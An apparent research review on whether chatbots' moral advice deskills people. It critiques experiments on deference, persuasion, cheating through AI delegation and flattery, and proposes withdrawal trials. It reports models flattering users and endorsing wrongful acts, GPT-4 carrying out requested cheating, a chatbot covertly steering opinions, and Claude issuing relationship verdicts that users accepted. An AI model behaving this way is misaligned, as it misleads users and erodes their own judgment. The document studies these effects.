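Chatbots are unlikely to weaken people's moral judgment unless people follow their moral advice. In experiments, many people move toward whatever the chatbot recommends, about as far as they would for a human advisor, and some still hold the new opinion two weeks later. It is less clear whether they find the chatbot's reasons convincing or adopt its view without weighing them, which is called moral deference. Deference matters more for deskilling because it would give people less practice at moral judgment. However, these experiments measured people's opinions and did not test whether anyone had become worse at judging alone.

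### A laptop promised to an uncle

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments in the United Kingdom on everyday dilemmas. In one, someone agrees to sell their uncle an old laptop for $200, then finds that a buyer online would pay $300. Participants marked what the seller should do on a scale from −50 (the selfish choice, selling online) to 50 (the altruistic choice, keeping the promise).

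In Study 1, 189 people read six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice. In the laptop dilemma, the selfish advice was that the extra $100 could pay for future upgrades and the uncle would probably understand. The altruistic advice was that keeping the promise would build trust. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from Frederick Shields, who had a doctorate in philosophy. People who read selfish advice gave answers 13 to 15 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. The supposed author made no detectable difference to their answers, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

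Study 2 tested whether an AI's track record matters. Each of 490 people first judged one dilemma alone, then tried out AdviceAI, a supposedly experimental chatbot that the researchers had instructed to be either useful or useless. When one participant asked the useless version about teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. AdviceAI then appeared to give advice on the original dilemma, though both versions used the same prepared text as Study 1. Participants then judged the dilemma again.

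Landes and colleagues report an average change of 18.5 points, but this seems to count movement both toward and away from the advice. Their statistical model gives the average movement toward the advice.

| Advice on the dilemma | AI had been useful | AI had been absurd |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish | 17.6 points | 17.6 points |
| Altruistic | 6.2 points | 11.5 points |

The average of the four figures is about 13 points. Altruistic advice may have had less effect because people already leaned that way and so could shift less. The absurd advice did not make people more resistant, even though they had rated that version of AdviceAI far lower. However, the final advice was sensible, and people rated the AI much more favorably after reading it, so they may have judged that message on its own.

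Study 3 put 663 people through a similar procedure with the useful chatbot, but it gave all of them a selfish recommendation. One group saw the original reasons, and another saw a neutral restatement of the dilemma instead. A third saw absurd reasons, for example that the laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated if it sold for only $200.

| Reasons given | Average change |
| --- | --- |
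| Good reasons | About 10 points toward the selfish choice |
| No reasons | 7 points toward the selfish choice |
| Absurd reasons | 7 points toward the altruistic choice |

The figure for good reasons is an estimate based on the combined average of the first two groups. Good reasons and no reasons did not differ to a statistically significant degree. The absurd reasons seem to have backfired, but the researchers had not predicted this and advise caution about it.

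### Deference or reconsideration

Landes and colleagues conclude that people were deferring, though not blindly. Removing the reasons didn't weaken the advice, which suggests that the reasons weren't what persuaded people. Nor were people less influenced by an AI that had just recommended interpretive dance, which suggests that they weren't relying on the advisor's reputation. The researchers think people follow a rule of thumb, accepting a recommendation that seems good enough unless they notice something obviously wrong with it.

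This explanation fits the results, but so do others. The experiment did not show that reasons add nothing. A rough calculation from the published figures gives good reasons an advantage of about 3 points, with a 95 percent interval from −1 to 7, so they could have doubled the effect of a bare recommendation.

People who received a recommendation without an argument could also see the main reason for selling to the stranger, because the dilemma itself said that the stranger would pay $300 and the uncle had offered $200. The recommendation may have prompted them to reconsider the dilemma and give more weight to the money. If so, they changed their minds through their own thinking.

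Study 3 also had no group that judged the dilemma twice without advice, so some of the 7-point change could be drift. But drift alone can't explain why the group given absurd reasons moved the other way. Those people evidently read the reasons and reacted to them, either because they noticed a warning sign or because they were weighing the reasons all along.

Researchers could distinguish deference from understanding with a follow-up case like the one Hills imagined for Eleanor, who accepts that eating meat is wrong without knowing why. After the advice, they could add that the uncle had turned down another laptop because he was counting on this one. People who had thought about why the extra money might justify breaking the promise should see that this weakens the argument for breaking it, while those who had only adopted the AI's conclusion would have less basis for judging the change.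 As another test, researchers could give people the reasons without a recommendation.

### Advice about the footbridge

A larger experiment, reported in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), also compared advice with and without an argument. It used the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. In May 2023, participants read advice that ChatGPT had written the previous December. The researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor", and removed the argument from half the versions. The table shows how many of the 1,269 people in the analysis thought it right to push the stranger.

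| Source and form of advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |

(Krügel and colleagues published the experiment in a journal in 2026 as *Justification optional*. The design and the 1,269 participants are the same, so it counts as one study.)

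The direction of the advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points, and adding an argument made no significant difference. This is stronger evidence that arguments add little than the laptop experiment provided, because bare advice to push was slightly more effective than the same advice with an argument. But as with the laptop, the question already contains the main argument's key facts, in this case that pushing would save five lives and end one. To find out whether people respond to an AI's reasons, researchers would need a dilemma whose most important consideration isn't obvious until someone points it out.

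The figures may also overstate how easily advice sways people. As planned, the researchers counted only participants who could later say who had advised them and what the advice was, which removed some who had paid little attention to it. They also had no group without advice. The best available indication of opinion without advice comes from a Japanese experiment by Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, in which 27 percent of 130 people approved of pushing before seeing any AI text. If Americans start from a similar figure, the advice to push had a large effect and the advice against pushing had a small one.

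Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any advice as an easy way out of a painful choice. Their participants found advice with an argument more plausible than advice without one, but were no more likely to follow it. Those who followed ChatGPT's advice also rated it as more plausible than others rated the same advice from a moral advisor, even though they considered ChatGPT less of a moral authority. The researchers think people followed the advice first and found it plausible afterward. Tamura and colleagues found that people who had more difficulty with a dilemma were more likely to reverse their judgment after reading ChatGPT's counterarguments. This fits the idea of an easy way out, but people who find a choice difficult may also start with weaker opinions about it.

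### When explanations did matter

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) found, in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, that an AI influenced people's moral judgments considerably more when it gave reasons. Their experiment adapted Solomon Asch's classic studies of conformity, in which people hear a group give wrong answers before they give their own. In Moscow, 165 people judged 18 moral dilemmas. Some first heard answers on a video call from people secretly working with the researchers. Others heard an AI's answers, either alone or with a sentence or two of philosophical justification. A control group heard no answers. On most of the dilemmas, the answers participants heard went against common moral norms.

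The AI that explained its answers influenced people about as much as the human group did, and significantly more than the AI that only gave answers. In interviews, people who had heard answers without explanations tended to dismiss the AI as badly trained. This is compatible with the "good enough" rule, since a strange answer may look like a malfunction until the AI explains it. But most people who read the unexplained advice to push a stranger off a bridge agreed with it, even though that advice is also strange.

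The experiment is too weak to settle the matter. The "AI" was a set of recordings in a synthetic voice that a researcher played on cue. The paper also describes its conformity score confusingly. The score measures the distance between people's answers and those of the control group, who had heard no other answers, but the paper treats a small distance as a sign of conformity.

People facing group pressure on the video call privately wrote down a different answer from the one they had said aloud in 56 percent of cases, compared with under 3 percent in either AI group. Venerina and colleagues infer that the AI with explanations changed people's minds. It may have, but people also have little reason to hide their opinion from a machine, so matching answers don't show that the AI changed their minds.

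There is stronger evidence that AI and human advisors have similar influence. *What Should (A)I Do?*, a dissertation by Wolff (2026), reports this finding in four studies, including one in which people made a decision before receiving advice. When an AI and a human gave conflicting advice, people chose based on its content and how helpful it seemed, and showed no general preference for either source. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that people defer to chatbots more readily than to one another, although chatbots do let people get advice more often.

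### Persuasion that pushes toward the middle

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot's influence on people's moral opinions lasts two weeks. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people rated eight acts, such as a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the person's opinion without saying so. For the other four, it talked about something neutral, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs. Forty-seven of the participants rated all the acts again 14 to 16 days later.

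The researchers had instructed the chatbot to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below 5.

| Condition | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The chatbot argued for a lower rating when someone's first rating was high and a higher one when it was low, so these changes could partly be regression to the mean. Suppose a woman usually rates the teacher's act at about 6, but her answers vary from day to day. If she happens to give it an 8, the chatbot tries to lower her rating. When she rates it again, she will probably answer close to 6 whether or not the chatbot persuaded her. Likewise, someone whose first rating is unusually low will tend to give a higher one the second time.

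The neutral chats alone can't correct for this problem, because their average combines high first ratings, which tend to fall, with low ones, which tend to rise, and the two movements cancel out. Teng and colleagues therefore compared each kind of persuasion with neutral chats that had started on the same side of the scale. Right after the chat, only the persuaded ratings had changed, so this comparison still shows an immediate effect. The evidence was weaker for leniency than for strictness.

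The evidence that the effect lasted two weeks is weaker. In that time, the high ratings from neutral chats fell significantly, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. The researchers take this as evidence that persuasion lasted, but it means that the neutral ratings were moving toward the persuaded ones. Showing a lasting effect would require the persuaded ratings to have fallen further from the first rating to the last than the matched neutral ones, and the paper does not report that comparison.

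The paper also describes the effects as growing stronger over the two weeks, although the ratings did not change significantly in that time. Regression to the mean could produce such a small increase, since people remember their first answer after five minutes but probably not after two weeks. Because the neutral chats never mentioned the act, the experiment can't separate the effect of the chatbot's persuasion from the effect of thinking about the act for five minutes.

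Tamura's experiment has a similar problem. ChatGPT's counterarguments always opposed the person's first judgment, and about a third of people reversed it (32 percent when the choice was whether to divert the trolley with a switch, and 37 percent in the footbridge version). The experiment had no group that answered twice without seeing a counterargument, so it is impossible to tell how many would have changed their answer anyway.

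### A better test of lasting influence

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, randomly assigned 124 people to one of two chatbots. One argued from moral rules, such as never harming an innocent person, and the other argued for whatever would produce the best overall outcome. Participants first judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed the same dilemmas with their chatbot a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. Regression to the mean should affect both groups equally, so it can't explain a difference between them.

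In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm overall. In the other ten, it would not, so both ways of thinking reject it. If I is the share of harmful acts a person rejects in the first set and C the share they reject in the second, the standard formulas for the two moral leanings are:

Concern for outcomes: U = C − I

Concern for rules: D = I / (1 − U)

Someone who rejects four of the ten beneficial harms and nine of the ten others has U = 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and D = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

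Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in concern for rules and 0.98 in concern for outcomes, with each group leaning the way its chatbot had argued. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The difference in concern for rules had shrunk by about 40 percent, which is more than the "only slight decay" described in the abstract. Still, this study is the best evidence that a chatbot can change moral opinions for at least two weeks. Its main weakness is that about a fifth of the original 160 participants did not complete all three sessions.

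Lyu and colleagues think people had internalized the chatbot's arguments. But the final test used the same 20 dilemmas, so people may instead have remembered the conclusions they had reached with the chatbot. New dilemmas would have shown whether people could apply those arguments themselves.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, asked about public policies after the dilemmas and included a group without AI. The rule-based chatbot increased concern for rules relative to that group, and people with more of this concern were less supportive of new policies such as mandatory vaccination. This suggests that the chatbot may influence views on topics it never discussed. But the researchers measured moral leanings and policy views in the same session, and other differences between people could explain part of the link between them.

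### Changed opinions are not lost skill

None of these results shows moral deskilling. A rise in U from 0.5 to 0.7 means that a person has become more concerned with outcomes, and someone who now thinks the seller should take the $300 has changed their answer, but neither change means the person has become better or worse at moral thinking. The second person may have noticed a consideration they had missed, or accepted the AI's answer without thinking. In either case, they might judge the next dilemma just as well as before.

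Even clear deference to a chatbot would not be evidence of lost skill. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine because of a false fire message still knew how to check for a fire. Deference could lead to deskilling if people deferred so often that they lost practice, but an hour-long experiment can't show this.

*When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to a test of moral skill, because participants wrote down their moral reasoning alone after working with an AI. 217 university students first wrote, alone, how a self-driving car should choose between its passenger and pedestrians, and why. They then discussed the question online in groups of three for ten minutes and answered it alone again. In some groups, the third member was GPT-5 posing as a student, and most participants didn't notice.

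When the hidden AI was supportive, students backed or qualified an average of 86 percent of their claims during the discussion, compared with 76 percent in all-human groups. An AI that challenged people made no such difference. Afterward, the explanations students wrote alone were only slightly more complex, and few students had changed their decision.

This is mildly encouraging, since the supportive AI improved the discussion without any sign of harm. But ten minutes is too short for anyone to lose a skill, and students who think they are talking to a classmate aren't learning to rely on a machine. The complexity score is also a limited measure of skill, because it rises when people mention a wider range of moral concerns, whether or not they weigh them well.

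Nobody appears to have published a withdrawal test of moral skill. Žnidarič and colleagues found that the literature on moral deskilling is mostly conceptual work and narrative reviews. They mention one classroom quasi-experiment, by Ivanov (2023), which found a modest link between AI and students' development. They consider this link consistent with AI displacing human contact and reflection, but a withdrawal test would have to measure moral judgment directly.

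### The missing withdrawal test

Such a trial could randomly assign adults to three groups for six months.

| Group | Weekly task |
| --- | --- |
| AI advice | Describe a moral problem from their own life to a chatbot, read its recommendation and reasons, then decide |
| Practice alone | Choose a similar problem, then write down a decision and the reasons for it without AI |
| No exercise | None, but avoid asking AI for moral advice |

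Two comparison groups are necessary because writing about a moral problem every week may itself improve people's judgment. If the AI group finished below both its starting level and the group with no exercise, that would be evidence of deskilling. If the AI group improved, but less than the group that practiced alone, its members would have missed some learning without losing a skill. Researchers could study never-skilling by running the same trial with people starting out in nursing or social work, who still have to learn the moral side of their job.

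Everyone would take an unaided test at the start, after six months, and a month after the AI group had stopped using the chatbot. The test should use new cases, so that nobody could repeat a conclusion the chatbot had given them. Participants would pick out the important facts from a long description, explain how they weighed them, and reconsider when one fact changed. Judges who didn't know each person's group would score the answers.

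Tests in a trial of how chatbot advice affects moral skill should not score people's verdicts. Chatbots can change people's moral opinions, so a test that rewarded particular verdicts would count a change of opinion as a change in skill. The trial should also include a real choice, such as whether to report an overpayment.

At each test, a random half of every group could earn a bonus for careful answers, which would help separate lost ability from reduced effort. The chatbot's records would show who read the reasons and who looked only at the recommendation, but people would have chosen which to do, so differences between them might not be caused by reading the reasons.

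The trial would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 390 people in each. If first-test scores correlate at 0.6 with later scores, adjusting for first-test scores reduces the number to about 250 per group. If a fifth of participants then dropped out, as in Lyu's experiment, three groups would require recruiting nearly 950 people.

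It would also be hard to keep the comparison groups away from chatbots for half a year. Researchers could ask everyone to report their AI use and measure how much it differed between groups. Even then, finding no loss would not rule out a slower one. People in the AI group would still make most of their everyday moral choices alone, and the Finnish accountants had relied on their software for years before anyone discovered that they had lost skills.

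## Cheating through AI and reliance on flattering advice

Moral conduct can change much faster than moral skill. In several experiments, people acted less honestly or became less willing to apologize within minutes of using an AI. They may have felt less responsible, or believed a chatbot's claim that they had done nothing wrong.

### Reporting die rolls for money

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people to report die rolls. Each participant watched ten rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. The honest total was 35 cents, but anyone who reported a six each time got 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a simple computer program to report for them.

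| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participant | Typed in each roll | 95% |
| Program following rules | Chose a number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Program trained on examples | Picked an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of past reports | About 50% |
| Program given a goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

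The figures come from two experiments. The 597 people in the first could not choose whether to use the program. In the second, with 801 people, those offered the program could refuse it. About half used it, and they cheated about as much as the people who had no choice.

People didn't choose dial settings at random, although the figure for the dial might suggest it. Only one of the seven settings counted as honest, so random choices would have been honest about 14 percent of the time. But according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those who cheated did so to the fullest extent, whereas random choice would have put only a sixth of them there.

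### Moral distance

Köbis and colleagues think people are reluctant to cheat because they dislike seeing themselves as dishonest or having others see them that way. Using a machine can weaken this reluctance by creating moral distance, the sense that an act is less one's own because something else carries it out. In the institute's *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview about the study, Zoe Rahwan compares this to sending a drone into a store to take something instead of shoplifting in person.

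A vague instruction also gives people deniability. Someone who sets a dial to "maximize profit" never has to say that a two should be reported as a six. When participants in a later experiment wrote their instructions in ordinary language, some only hinted at cheating. Scientific American quotes one who wrote, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad."

People who wrote explicit rules had no such excuse, yet about a quarter of them cheated, compared with 5 percent of people who reported for themselves. The researchers had not expected this result, which suggests that distance from the act increases cheating even without deniability. People cheated much more with the dial, which fits the deniability account, but the wording could also explain it, since maximizing profit sounds like a sensible aim in a paid task.

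Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues tested these explanations separately in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, with 788 people who all used the dial. Half could preview what the program would report at each setting. That half studied the preview and predicted their earnings more accurately than the others but cheated just as much, so uncertainty about what the dial did was evidently not the reason for cheating.

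The researchers also changed the labels to "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" for half the participants. With the original labels, 31 percent chose the most dishonest setting and 11 percent the honest one. With the new labels, 20 percent chose the most dishonest setting and 30 percent the honest one.

This is good evidence that people who cheat through a machine can judge as well as before. If they had lost the ability to recognize cheating, a new label would not have restored it immediately. But participants who saw the original labels thought choosing a high setting was more acceptable, so some may not have noticed that they faced a moral choice. Although noticing is part of moral skill, the researchers assigned the labels at random, so the lapse was caused by the wording rather than a lack of practice.

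The moral-cost account is harder to confirm. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about guilt and responsibility and found no clear pattern. Engelmann's participants reported little guilt regardless of which labels they saw.

Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, found more direct signs that people use AI to shed responsibility. Participants divided $10 between themselves and another person, and could involve ChatGPT if they accepted a much longer experiment. About 35 percent did, and they gave away significantly less. People were more likely to involve the AI if they attributed more responsibility to it, or if they generally cared more about others, perhaps because this second group would have felt worse about keeping the money unaided. One would not expect people who care more about others to have the least moral skill. However, participants chose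 whether to involve ChatGPT, so some may have already decided to keep more.

Other people may not accept AI as an excuse. In an experiment reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants held a person more responsible for a team's morally bad outcome if the person's teammate was an AI than if it was another human.

If people routinely cheated through machines, they could eventually lose moral skill, because they would get less practice at facing a dishonest act and deciding against it. They could also lose a source of feedback, since people can learn from an assistant's refusal that they have asked for something wrong. In the experiment with written instructions, people requested about as much cheating from a human assistant as from a language model. But when the instructions called for full cheating, GPT-4 complied 93 percent of the time and the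 human assistants only 42 percent, even though they lost money by refusing. However, newer models may refuse more often than GPT-4 did, and 74 percent of participants said they would rather do such a task themselves next time.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Chatbots can also affect how responsible people feel for something they have already done. Language models tend to agree with users too much or flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. In the Science paper *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did.

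That figure seems to be a difference in percentage points, averaged over three sets of prompts. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time and the models about 87 percent. The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers used only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human rate was zero by definition. The models sided with the poster in 51 percent of these cases. The third set described harmful or dishonest acts, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a document, and the models endorsed 47 percent of them.

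To measure the effect on users, Cheng and colleagues asked 800 people in the United States to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot. The chatbot took some people's side and disapproved of what others had done. People whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The effects were larger in two experiments where 1,605 people imagined being in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. When participants wrote to the other person, 50 percent of those with flattering advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of those with disapproving advice.

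Even so, people rated the flattering replies as better and trusted the chatbot more. They also rated their likelihood of using it again 13 percent higher.

The experiments compared flattery only with disapproval, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. They therefore can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. The researchers also didn't know who had been at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants who felt more in the right may have been correct.

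As in the other experiments on moral advice, participants had changed their opinion rather than lost a skill, and a different reply might have led the same person to apologize that day. The flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may have made it easier for people to feel blameless.

Users also prefer flattering chatbots, which gives them a reason to return, and a company that trains its models on users' ratings may make them more flattering. This could lead to moral deskilling if it cut people off from honest feedback, which Vallor thinks they need to build moral skill. A friend who says "you were unfair to her" makes a person reconsider. Someone who takes every quarrel to a flattering chatbot instead might stop asking how the other person saw it, and after some years might be worse at working that out.

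### Users who hand over value judgments

Laboratory experiments can't show how often people leave moral judgments to a chatbot in ordinary life. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They did so as part of a search for signs of disempowerment, which they define as having inaccurate beliefs, making value judgments that don't reflect one's own values, or acting against those values.

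The researchers could not see users' values directly, so they measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out conversations where the issue hardly arose, such as requests for technical help, and a stronger Claude model rated the rest. The table gives the scale for value judgments, with frequencies from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Rating | What the user does | Frequency |
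| --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | Occasionally asks for Claude's opinion on values but keeps the final say | 1 in 70 conversations |
| Moderate | Regularly has Claude decide what is right or wrong | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Systematically leaves moral judgment to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |

In one group of severe cases, users asked Claude about their romantic partners over dozens or hundreds of messages, with questions such as "am I wrong" and "what should I do." Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, and the users accepted this without apparent reasoning of their own. Across the moderate and severe cases, users nearly always asked for Claude's judgment and rarely disputed it.

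The frequencies are approximate. In tests, the model's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but on a four-level scale (including "none"), the model could still have mistaken moderate cases for severe ones. The researchers found no case in this sample where a user had clearly made a judgment against their own values, but they could have detected one only if the user had said so in the same conversation.

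Sharma and colleagues analyzed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgments got a higher share of thumbs up than average, but those with signs that the distortion had actually happened got a lower share. Those signs often included regret, so one would expect low ratings.

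High ratings could create the same incentive as flattery. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores answers during training by how likely people are to prefer them. On 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed how common such answers were. Such training may therefore do little to discourage a chatbot from giving moral verdicts.

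The study does not measure skill, and Sharma and colleagues explicitly distinguish disempowerment from loss of ability. A person may be able to make a decision and still let an AI make it. Many of the users were in difficult circumstances. Someone whose marriage is collapsing may want a verdict because they are exhausted, and might once have asked a sister.

Still, these conversations resemble the feared cause of moral deskilling more closely than the experiments on cheating and flattery do, because users who repeatedly accept verdicts without thinking get less practice weighing moral considerations.

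### Following people for longer

Some evidence suggests that people act on chatbots' personal advice. In an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues, cited in *Tailored to you* (2026), people talked with an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a longer experiment, in which people talked with a chatbot every other day for three weeks. The experiment tracked their attitudes toward their relationships, which could affect whom they ask for advice, but it did not test moral skill.

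Researchers could test whether cheating through a machine has a lasting effect by having one group set goals for a program every week for six months while another group reports results by hand. Then everyone would report by hand. If the first group immediately became as honest as the second, moral distance would explain its earlier cheating. If it stayed less honest, researchers would still need to check whether its members could recognize dishonesty in unfamiliar cases, such as a padded expense claim. People who recognize it and cheat anyway have changed their habits or standards, but may not have lost any moral judgment.

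A similar trial could randomly assign people to a flattering chatbot, a candid one or none. At the start and end, participants would read about a quarrel between strangers and explain each side's case without AI. Researchers could also ask people the participants had quarreled with whether the participants ever apologized, since Cheng and colleagues measured only what people intended or wrote during the experiment.

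Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews, randomized trials and studies that follow users across many conversations. Researchers could not tell from chat records alone, even over several years, whether users were losing their moral judgment. A woman who asks for two moral verdicts in January and forty in June may be losing her ability to judge alone, or she may be facing more hard decisions because she is getting divorced. To find out, researchers would need her permission to link her chat records to tests of her judgment without AI, including one taken before she began asking for verdicts.

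## Ways of using AI that keep judgment in practice

If people lose judgment by leaving it to a machine, they might keep it by using the machine but still doing some of the judging themselves. Doctors, teachers and software designers have proposed several ways to do this. Researchers have tested some of them on technical tasks, but usually measured people's performance only while they had the AI. A few experiments also measured performance after the AI was taken away, but none of those involved moral decisions.

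### Answering before the AI does

A trainee doctor can write down a list of possible diagnoses before asking AI for one. BMJ's *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* (2026) warns that trainees who always get the first list from AI don't practice making one, and so could fail to learn the skill at all (never-skilling).

Designers use the term cognitive forcing for features that make people think about a problem before they can accept a machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared three such features. People looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI recognized the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some people had to answer before they saw its suggestion, and could then change their answer. Some had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others had to click a button to see it. The comparison groups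 either saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately or had no AI. The analysis included 199 people.

| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

With forcing, people were more than three times as likely to find the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse than people without AI. Forcing didn't improve results overall, apparently because people also rejected a few more good suggestions. By a rough calculation, people with forcing were right on 67 percent of the questions the AI got right, compared with 72 percent for people who saw the suggestion immediately.

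The three features did about equally well, so the experiment is no evidence that answering first prevents more errors than waiting half a minute. Answering first might still preserve skill better, because the person does the whole task every time. To find out, researchers would have to test people without the AI afterward.

The questions designers put to users also make a difference. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plan for a piece of writing and the draft that went with it. Asking people to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to their mental load. Asking what would happen if a step changed was less effective, although people thought it was more helpful. Asking both questions may have been worse than asking one.

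In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played the board game Othello with an AI assistant and then without it. Those who had told the assistant more about their own thinking played better without it. This remained true after adjusting for the quality of their first move, which they chose before the assistant was available. But participants were not assigned to explain their thinking, and those who chose to may be people who learn more from any kind of practice.

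Before giving moral advice, a chatbot could ask for the user's decision and main reason. Someone wondering whether to report a colleague might write that they would talk to the colleague first, because the mistake looked accidental. They would then have weighed the problem on their own and could compare their reasons with the chatbot's. However, people who have written down a decision may defend it instead of reconsidering.

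The closest evidence comes from an experiment, cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Such judgments can take away a patient's freedom. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give language models, notes that some researchers have found forcing can make automation bias worse. The dermatology physicians had also answered first, and many still gave up correct answers.

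### Regular work without AI

Some hospitals want doctors to work without AI from time to time, much as airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand. Ang (2025) reported in The Straits Times that two Singapore health groups had moved to introduce "AI-free periods" for doctors. *Using medical AI as 'autopilot' risks deskilling of clinicians* (Ophthalmology Times, 2026) describes a proposal from researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital and safety experts at Lufthansa. They want hospitals to set a minimum amount of unaided practice and to monitor performance after introducing AI.

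Other hospitals are focusing on trainees. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that the US health system Banner Health examines every AI tool before trainees get it. Hospitals also have to decide which skills are worth the time, a question Eric Poon of Duke Health raised at the conference Tanner covered. He remarked that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable."

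It isn't clear how much unaided work is enough. The Polish endoscopists did nearly half their colonoscopies without AI after their clinics adopted it, far more than most rules for AI-free work would require, and their unaided results still fell. The Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, but their unaided results did not fall. If the Polish doctors had become less attentive rather than less able, more unaided work might not have helped unless someone also checked how carefully they were looking. Research on skill decay is more encouraging, since people lost accuracy more slowly when they had even infrequent chances to perform.

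AI-free work also leads to worse results when the AI is good. At the US veterans' hospitals, AI seems to have raised the adenoma detection rate by about five percentage points. If a similar hospital required one colonoscopy in ten to be AI-free, its doctors would find adenomas in about five fewer patients per 1,000 examined. The hospital could avoid this by having doctors practice finding polyps in recorded videos instead, although they would get no practice at steering the camera.

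People who consult chatbots about moral problems already make most of their everyday choices alone, so an AI-free Sunday would add little practice unless a hard problem came up that day. Handling some hard problems without AI would make more sense. For example, someone could settle disagreements with friends unaided and use AI only for decisions that require specialist knowledge. Unaided practice is risky here too, because a bad decision can hurt someone else.

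### Sending people a random sample

The Australian National University plan suggests that when organizations automate large numbers of decisions, the AI could pass a random sample of the different kinds of decision to people. Asking for human input every time would defeat the purpose of automation, but leaving everything to the machine makes its overseers complacent.

Suppose a city uses AI to decide 2,000 applications for emergency housing each month. If it sends a random 5 percent to its ten caseworkers, each gets ten a month. Caseworkers would ordinarily see only the applications the AI couldn't handle, but a random sample also includes easy ones. That matters if people learn to handle strange cases by working through simple ones, as argued in the plan.

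The sample could also serve as a continuing withdrawal test. If the caseworkers decide without seeing the AI's answer, and a panel later reviews their decisions, the city will know how well its staff judge typical cases unaided. But the monthly results would be imprecise. If the panel approves 80 of 100 decisions, the 95 percent interval extends about eight points either way, so a gradual decline of five points could go unnoticed for many months.

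Rare cases need a larger sample. If one application in 200 comes from a parent fleeing violence, the city receives ten a month, and a 5 percent sample would include only one every two months. The city could instead send half of these cases to people.

The plan also recommends leaving some systems entirely to people and using several AI systems, so that people have to judge between them. It doesn't test these proposals. The nearest evidence is the older finding that operators miss fewer failures if they regain control from time to time, but that finding doesn't concern moral skill.

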